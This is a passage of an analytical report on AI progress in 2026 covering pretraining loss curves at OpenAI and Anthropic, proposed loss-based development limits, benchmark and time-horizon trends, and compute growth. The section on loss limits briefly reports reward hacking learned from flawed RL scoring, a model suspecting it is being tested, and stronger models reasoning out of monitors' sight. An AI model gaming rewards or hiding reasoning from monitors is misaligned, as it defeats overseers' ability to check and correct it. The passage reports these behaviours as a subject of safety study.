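The last column shows the step to the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The fall in loss is half that of the previous column, but if the floor is 0.6, it needs nearly as large an increase in compute. The compute needed also depends on the exponent. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, which had an exponent of 0.050 and no floor, the first step would take 29 times the compute.

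Steady growth in compute doesn't produce an acceleration under any of these assumptions. If compute grows fivefold every year and the floor is 0.5, the loss falls from 0.90 by 0.086 in the first year and 0.067 in the second. Cotra and Denain also say that standard scaling laws would generally suggest a slowdown. To get METR's 0.156 drop each year from compute alone, OpenAI would have needed to multiply its compute by about 27 in the first year and then by about 900 in the second.

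GPT-4.5 is a reason to think that the illustration overstates the contribution of compute. Outside cost estimates are roughly consistent with GPT-4.5 having used ten times GPT-4's compute. Assuming a floor of 0.5, that increase should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.79, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. If OpenAI had kept getting so little from each extra FLOP, reaching 0.76 would have taken tens of thousands of times GPT-4.5's compute, which no developer has. Part of the shortfall may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and part from GPT-4.5's training data, since OpenAI reportedly thought the model was weak at code. Still, something besides the size of the training run very probably changed between GPT-4.5 and Astra.

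### Possible causes

A larger run was probably one cause. Under the hardware assumptions used earlier, GPT-6 Astra could have taken 7.8e26 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. This is close to the factor of 18 in the table, but the match is weak evidence because the floor is a guess and the share of Astra's compute that went to RL is unknown. The timing fits only partly, because Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, several months before Astra.

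gw thinks the default explanation should be delayed human research. Greg Brockman described Spud, the pretraining run that succeeded around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its staff had learned in the meantime, and then scaled up several times in quick succession because it already had the chips. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a large run of three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

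This account fits the dates and needs no new kind of progress, but it is awkward if Spud became GPT-5.5, as gentic.news believes. Two years of research would then only have returned OpenAI to GPT-4.5's loss, presumably with a cheaper model, and later runs would have to account for most of the fall in loss. If gw is right, some of the 2026 pace came from a one-time catch-up, so extending METR's steep line into 2027 would be a mistake.

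Ordinary progress in methods looks too slow to explain the fall without such a backlog. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better public datasets raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Together, these give a gain of about 44-fold in six years, which is less than twofold a year and only about 3.5-fold over two years. However, their runs used at most 1e19 FLOP, and a company's private methods may improve faster.

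The training data could also have become more like the test data. Training on more code makes a model better at predicting code, even if it improves little at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an unglamorous choice that may still bring gains, and Toby Ord has criticised OpenAI's chart on these grounds. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, partly tests Ord's criticism by measuring the loss of 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes a purely code-specific improvement less likely. However, losses on individual datasets agreed less well than losses on the mixes, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset.

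Ord is also concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. One possible source is OpenAI's switch from the cl100k tokeniser to o200k with GPT-4o, which the published losses may not correct for. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokeniser and 950 with the new one, and a model's errors on the file sum to 860. Its loss is 0.86 per old token but 0.905 per new token, so an improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would have looked like one from 0.91 to 0.905. The switch could make the curve look too flat from 2023 to 2025, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

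OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Every model predicts the same tokens, so a few unusually hard files raise all the losses together, which reduces the effect of chance variation on comparisons between models. A bias towards one style of code would be more serious, because a larger sample of the same code would not remove it.

AI-assisted research would be the most consequential explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools about tenfold after July 2026, five months after METR's break. The tools may have contributed to the newest models, but the increase came too late to have started the trend. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of pretraining advances, comparable to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he thinks most of AI's contribution to pretraining is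 still ahead. The best single explanation for the 2026 fall in loss is a backlog of research followed by larger runs. Outsiders could check most of this if OpenAI published each model's pretraining FLOP and its loss on ordinary prose.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded to Pachocki by citing Claude's losses. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. 机器之心 also gives scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, for the models below. Its article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released that model on November 9.

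| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
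| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

According to Kaplan, only the shapes of different companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude's loss of 0.237 therefore does not mean that it predicts text better than an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.761. Units alone can make a big difference. If a token averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.76 per token is 0.22 per character.

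METR has since added a note on Anthropic to its November analysis. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Claude's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this difference if gw's explanation is right, since Anthropic had no comparable backlog to clear.

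Anthropic's pretraining loss appears to fall faster in 2026 if one counts unreleased models. The loss of released models fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 0.022 a year. That is no faster than the fall from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 0.027 a year. The loss of unreleased models fell by 0.013 in three months. But unreleased models are dated by when Anthropic had them, and released models by when customers got them, so a line that starts with released models and ends with an internal one is too steep. For example, the August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out three months later.

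### Where loss and ability part ways

Kaplan objects to loss as a measure of progress mainly because it omits whatever a developer does after pretraining. The three Sonnet models in the table have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scores 10.5 points above the first. The gap is larger for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have losses within 0.002 of one another and AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL.

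Equal losses are less surprising if the models share a pretrained base, as GPT-4o and o1 probably do. In that case, loss measured the base correctly and later training accounts for the difference. GPT-4.5 is a better test because its base was clearly stronger than o3's, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, yet it scored lower, at 137. The unreleased Claude of August 2026 also had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score, so ranking models by loss would put both pairs in the wrong order.

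Ivanov estimated how much ability improves without any change in loss. His 19 open reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He adjusted their losses to remove the effect of different tokenisers, then fitted a formula of this kind:

ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The fit accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so a model released a year after another with the same loss should score about 7 points higher. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of their progress came without a lower loss, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that this share applies directly to closed models. The fit also can't be used to separate the effect of RL from that of distillation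 or other changes over time. But it suggests that loss is still a useful measure for reasoning models, since the rest of their improvement came with a lower loss.

The timing of the trends is harder to explain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began falling much faster in February 2026, but METR finds no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in its own, the MCI. OpenAI gained 22 points on the AECI in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while its loss hardly changed. Its gains then slowed to 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that period contains nearly all the improvement in loss, a fall of 0.141.

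Techkoll describes an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed on December 5. They suggest that a model's benchmark scores depend on both the strength of its base model and how well it uses extra output tokens. A model that has learned to reason at length gains more from extra pages of working than one that has not. Loss measures only the strength of the base model, while both capability indexes also reflect token use because they let models write as much as they need. Under this explanation, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using tokens from 2024, then more of the improvement came from the base model in 2026, and overall capability kept rising at a similar pace.

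This has some support from OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, as would be expected from a stronger base. If the hypothesis is right, scores should also follow loss more closely when evaluators limit every model to a short answer, which METR or anyone else with access could test. Its weakness is that it requires a coincidence in which gains from using tokens slowed just as pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved chips and staff to pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the index has an arbitrary scale, so a fall of 0.1 in loss may not be worth the same number of points at 0.75 as at 0.90. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

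### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour had been reached, with a separate milestone for each limit. A limit of 0.75 on OpenAI's test, for example, would allow GPT-6.2 Astra but not the unreleased model of November.

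Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score that models soon reach. A developer can measure it before RL begins, and may get early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Unlike a FLOP threshold, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan agrees that loss tracks ability much better than total training compute does. According to 机器之心, he also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP.

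*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: laboratories' losses are hard to compare, a loss does not correspond to any particular danger, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The comparison problem is the easiest to solve. Ivanov put models with different tokenisers on one scale by testing them on the same text and adjusting for the tokeniser. An outside body could do this for closed models if it kept the text secret, because a developer that had seen the test could train on it. It would also need access to the companies' base models, which they normally keep private. Until then, each company could set a limit on its own scale, but there would be no good way to tell whether OpenAI's 0.75 was as strict as Anthropic's 0.235.

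A harder problem is that developers could game the limit. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. point out that a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An inspector would notice that trick, but Kaplan gives subtler examples. Developers normally reduce the size of the training steps near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could postpone this until a later stage. They could also add other training objectives, or move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not count it.

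All of this can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because customers pay for the finished model and a company loses almost no business from a worse pretraining loss if RL makes up for it. Kaplan contrasts this with a limit on a capability index such as the ECI, where a company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying about its tests. The incentives do differ, but a company could also hold down the score of an unreleased model by testing it carelessly. An index score is also available only after the training that a limit is supposed to prevent.

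A limit on loss alone could allow more capable models than the ones it blocks. If developers had agreed in early 2025 not to go below 0.89 on OpenAI's test, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Ivanov's estimate implies that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, if the open models he studied are a good guide. The effect could be smaller, because developers who cannot improve their base models will put more effort into everything else. They could also invent better pretraining methods to use once the limit is lifted.

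Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous as well as ineffective. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and a mistake in scoring any one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He reports misalignment scores (lower is better) for four Claude models that went through post-training together: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores improved with the size of the pretrained model. But four models is a very small sample, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

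OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts the problem and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. He replies that pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. Neither company has published evidence showing which risk is larger, and Anthropic prefers a limit that also covers RL either way.

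Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model: a capability index, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators inside the companies would check unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues start out more critical but reach a similar position. They analysed the simplest version of OpenAI's idea, a halt of some months on any model with a lower loss, and judged it good but weaker than other proposals for slowing development. They would accept a loss limit as part of a larger agreement, and they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

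## Whether larger training runs still produce better models

People who argue about whether scaling still works often mean different things. Some mean that loss keeps falling as training compute grows. Others mean that a lower loss still makes the finished model more useful, or that the improvement is worth the cost of the larger run. Someone can accept the claim about loss and reject the one about cost, but people often use evidence for one claim in arguments about another.

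A developer could refute the claim about loss by training a model with a well-tuned recipe on ten times the compute and getting a clearly higher loss than its scaling law predicted. One such run would not be enough, because a bug or poor data can also raise the loss. The claim about usefulness would fail if a developer gave two pretrained models the same later training and the lower-loss model did no better at work people care about. The claim about cost is the easiest to refute. It fails if customers won't pay for the larger model, or if the developer could have bought the same improvement for less with reinforcement learning (RL), better data or longer reasoning. It can also fail one year and hold the next, because chips get cheaper.

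### The sceptical case

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end", because there is only one internet and its text is not growing. That argument concerns the supply of text rather than the returns from scaling, so it does not imply that a larger run on enough text would fail.

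In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, the podcast host Bell gives an outsider's history of OpenAI's Orion training run. OpenAI began the run in mid-2023, reportedly spent $500 million on it, and intended it to become GPT-5, but released the model as GPT-4.5. Bell liked using it to critique his writing, but describes the general reaction as "a bit better" for ten times the cost. OpenAI later withdrew the model.

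Larger training runs elsewhere did not at first produce very large jumps in AI progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted the lack of such jumps, although several runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's by then.

Other critics doubt the measures of progress. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that METR's time-horizon chart is intriguing but hardly makes sense. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's main result should have been the models' low success rate on messy tasks, those with more of the features that make real jobs harder than test problems. No model METR had tested by then succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messiest half of its tasks. Those models are now far behind the frontier, but whether tidy tasks overstate progress is still an open question.

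GPT-4.5 is the sceptics' best example, and it is mainly evidence against the claim about cost. Its loss was lower than GPT-4o's, though by less than a scaling law would suggest. It was also more capable, scoring 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's data, 8 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the much cheaper GPT-4.1 scores 137.5.

### Different sizes of the same model

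The clearest public evidence on size comes from models released in several sizes on the same day. The sizes share most of their data and methods, so a difference in scores is more likely to be due to size. Meta's Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, all trained on roughly the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute was roughly proportional to their parameter counts.

| Llama 3.1 | ECI | 90 percent interval | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
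|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 | |
| 70 billion | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 | 10.8 points |
| 405 billion | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 4.6 points |

The larger model was better in every comparison. The gain was smaller at the largest scales, but the intervals are too wide to establish that returns were diminishing. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 to 11 points, the fivefold annual growth in the largest runs would add roughly 3 to 8 points a year. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this rough estimate implies that about half of the progress or more came from factors other than compute growth.

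OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, all released on July 9, 2026, follow the same order, although OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes. Sol scores 161.1, Terra 158.9 and Luna 156.2. Developers often use a large model to help train smaller ones in the same family, which narrows such gaps, so the comparison probably understates what the larger run contributed.

### The large models of 2026

Anthropic hasn't published parameter counts or FLOP totals for Claude Mythos Preview or the Fable models. The pretraining losses that Kaplan released on December 4 are lower for these models than for earlier Claude models, but the size of a training run can't be determined from its loss. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous top model, and some analysts infer that it is about five times as large. Price is some evidence of size, but weak, as GPT-4.5 showed. In a LessWrong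 thread started by tdko, a commenter guessed from GPT-5's cost and speed that it was about as large as GPT-4.1 and had taken less compute than the biggest runs. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than those runs.

Fable 5 came out twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher on the ECI. Methods had little time to improve between the two releases, so Fable 5's larger size is a likely cause of the gain. But its clear lead over Anthropic's smaller models lasted less than seven weeks. In late July, Claude Opus 5, probably a smaller model, scored 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5.

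The later Mythos models kept improving. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. It also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train", and Bell connects this remark with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that week. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the ECI, 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, which was released seven weeks earlier. The existing trend would have added 1.9 points in that time, so the new base brought no visible extra jump. But GPT-5.5 scores 21 points above GPT-4.5, whose pretraining loss was about the same. Most of that difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including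 longer reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented large run, because OpenAI and Nvidia disclosed the number and type of chips. Its gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests were very uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for software flaws found June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
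| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life science) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Some of these abilities are useful. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But a general improvement in the pretrained model should have raised the life-science score too, unless that test requires an ability the model still lacks. RL and targeted training therefore probably mattered a great deal.

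Astra also finished a set of computer-use tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 75 for Sol. Outsiders can't infer from this that Astra is a small model, because a model that needs fewer steps can finish sooner even if each step is slower.

METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic offers the best-informed outside opinion on diminishing returns. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

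### The record from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2

The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists the main record-holders since then.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
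| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

Astra's first score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its second score and Fable 5.2's score come from Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method between the two Astra scores. That change may explain why the second is three points higher.

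From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. If the new method also added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the rate was about 17 a year. Both rates are above the trend of 14 points a year, so the index provides no evidence that progress has stalled. Most of the gain above the trend came after June 2026, when Astra and Fable 5.2 appeared, but two models are too few to establish that progress sped up.

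A single overall score also does not show differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6.2 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2 and has the lowest loss of any model OpenAI has released. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, and found in *AI #197* that Astra "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one user's judgement, but it illustrates how later training can waste some of a stronger base model's capabilities.

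### METR's results for late 2026

In November, METR extended its test suite with some open-ended work and with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, about tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week.

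This pace is fast even to people who follow the field closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would reach about 46 hours by September, which fits the result for Astra.

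The time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old suite had few long tasks. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

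Models did much worse when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but it has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend.

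RL is a likely reason for the difference, since nobody has an automatic check for a good research idea. Pretraining doesn't need such a check, because it learns from any text. If larger pretraining runs still bring broad improvements, judgement should improve along with mathematics and code, so tasks that need judgement may eventually be a better test of pretraining than the time horizon.

### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

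In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. OpenAI and Google have published data on work that their own employees gave to models. The models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also estimated horizons for the same models by converting their ECI scores to METR's scale. These estimates were roughly 6 hours for the models at Google and 9 hours for those at OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long as the companies' data showed.

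OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap is real. Two other tests support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In early November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model then scored only 12 percent.

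The size of Naam's ratios is less reliable, because an 80 percent success rate is very sensitive to impossible tasks. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could do. Employees sometimes ask for things that are impossible, or forget to give the model a file it needs. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t is:

success = p / (1 + t/h)

Here p is the share of tasks that are possible, and h is the task length at which the model completes half of the possible ones. If h is 8 hours, the horizons are as follows.

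| Share of tasks that are possible | 80 percent horizon | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 85% | 30 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 81% | 6 minutes | 5.0 hours |

When 19 percent of the tasks are impossible, the same model's 80 percent horizon falls 20-fold, while its 50 percent horizon falls by less than half. Naam discusses this objection from critics in an addendum. A comparison at 50 percent success would be much more informative.

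The two kinds of data may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the task, while an employee who knows the code might do the same job much faster. The same model could therefore have a much shorter time horizon when measured against the employee's time. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale adds further error.

Naam's claim about the trend matters more to the question of larger runs. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecast from June to October, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. But METR's measured trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, gives only 2.2-fold growth in four months, so the gap could have tripled only if the forecast was steeper than that trend or OpenAI's internal horizon shrank. Naam's largest ratios, 133 and 177, have a similar weakness, because they compare the companies' figures with an estimated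 26.7 hours for the most capable model on September 1 rather than with estimates for the same models.

Astra came out during those months, so slow growth would suggest that OpenAI's largest run helped less with real work than with benchmarks. Employees may also have given the better model harder tasks, which would hide part of the improvement.

METR avoided this problem in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving every participant the same task. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup between models released four months apart. This was a pilot on one task whose result a program could measure, so it doesn't settle how much models have improved at messier work.

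Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a week does not mean a model can reliably do a week of someone's job, but his data are not good enough to show that progress on real work is slow.

### Whether the gain is worth its price

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive" and think it already costs too much for many tasks. They expect most of the early revenue to come from fields where a slightly better answer is worth a lot, such as chip design and trading. On that view, a larger model can be a good investment even if most customers never use it.

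GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a task with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $4.50. That is a trivial amount for a task that saves an engineer an afternoon, but too much for sorting a customer's email.

A large model can also repay its cost indirectly. Its developer can use it to write training data or distil it into a cheaper model, and the revenue is then attributed to the smaller model. This makes it hard for outsiders to test whether a large model repaid its cost. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so both companies evidently expect more compute to pay for itself. That is only a hint, because much of the money goes to experiments and serving customers, and the companies could be wrong.

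### What changed in six large jumps

The next table compares pairs of models from the same developer. The scores for Sol and Astra come from Lee, and the others come from Epoch AI's earlier data.

| Jump | ECI | Pretraining scale | RL | Inference compute | Algorithms and data | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 113 to 126 | Much larger | Minor | Little change | Some change likely | Fairly well, from leaked hardware data |
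| GPT-4o to o1 (December 2024) | 129 to 143 | Probably the same base | Much more | Much more | New RL methods | Well, from equal losses and OpenAI's charts |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 129 to 138 | Much larger | Minor | Little change | Unknown | Fairly well, from loss, price and cost estimates |
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 134 to 142 | No visible change | More | More | Unknown | Fairly well, from equal losses |
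| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (June 2026) | 158 to 162 | Probably larger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poorly, from price and outside guesses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 162 to 166 | Probably larger | Probably more | Unknown | Probably better | Partly, from the chip count |

Larger pretraining runs and RL have each produced big gains when the other changed little. GPT-4 is good evidence for pretraining, and o1 is good evidence for RL combined with longer reasoning. The last two jumps look small mainly because so little time separates the models in each pair. Those jumps matter most for judging whether scaling works now, and outsiders know the least about them.

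### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Even with full disclosure, no one could assign each cause a definite share of the improvement, because the causes depend on one another. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that a stronger pretrained model improves faster during RL. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer measures the share of tasks that a weak and a strong pretrained model can each do.

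| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base | 20% | 40% |
| Strong base | 30% | 65% |

The total gain from the weak base without RL to the strong base with it is 45 points. If the developer improves the base first, pretraining adds 10 points and RL adds 35. If it applies RL first, RL adds 20 points and the better base then adds 25. Pretraining gets 22 percent of the credit in the first order and 56 percent in the second, though the models are the same. The developer could average the two percentages, but that would be a convention.

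The effect of algorithms is also hard to separate from that of training compute. Some designs barely help in a small run but help a great deal in a large one, as with the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. When a developer adopts such a design and enlarges its run, part of the gain depends on both changes. Inference compute is hard to separate too. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol, so some of a better model's benefit may appear as a lower cost per answer instead of a higher score.

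A developer could measure these joint effects by training models with both the old and new recipes at both the old and new scales. At the frontier, the additional large run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce a model with no buyers. Smaller versions of the experiment are affordable, but they would miss the benefits of methods that help only at large scale.

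## How much further training compute can grow

Developers can raise a run's training compute by using more chips, faster chips, a longer run, better utilisation or lower precision. Outsiders know enough about the hardware behind GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra for a rough comparison. Both growth columns start from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Factor | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Growth a year | GPT-6 Astra | Growth a year |
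|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 200,000 | 2.4-fold | 100,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 16-bit speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 3.1e14 | 9.9e14 | 1.6-fold | 2.5e15 | 1.8-fold |
| Days of running × utilisation | 31 | 29 | none | 36 | very little |
| Total FLOP | 2.1e25 | 5e26 | 3.9-fold | 7.8e26 | 2.8-fold |

The Grok 4 column assumes that xAI used every chip in Colossus 1, and the Astra column assumes 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. On these assumptions, nearly all the growth came from more and faster chips. Both totals grew more slowly than Epoch AI's fivefold annual trend for the largest runs since 2020.

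Raising utilisation can't add much training compute. A developer at 40 percent today would get a one-time gain of 2.5 times by reaching 100 percent, and no real cluster gets near that.

Chip speed will keep rising, but recent gains depend increasingly on low precision. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Nvidia's GB300 rack does 1,080 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, compared with 720 for the GB200 rack. The two racks are about equally fast with 8-bit numbers. By Vladimir Nesov's figures, a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic but only about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, and a Rubin rack draws about 1.6 times as much power. A developer that keeps training in 16-bit would therefore get almost no more FLOP per watt from Rubin. Switching to 8-bit gives a large gain, but a developer can make that switch only once, and there is little room to reduce precision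 below 4-bit.

### Why very long runs stop paying

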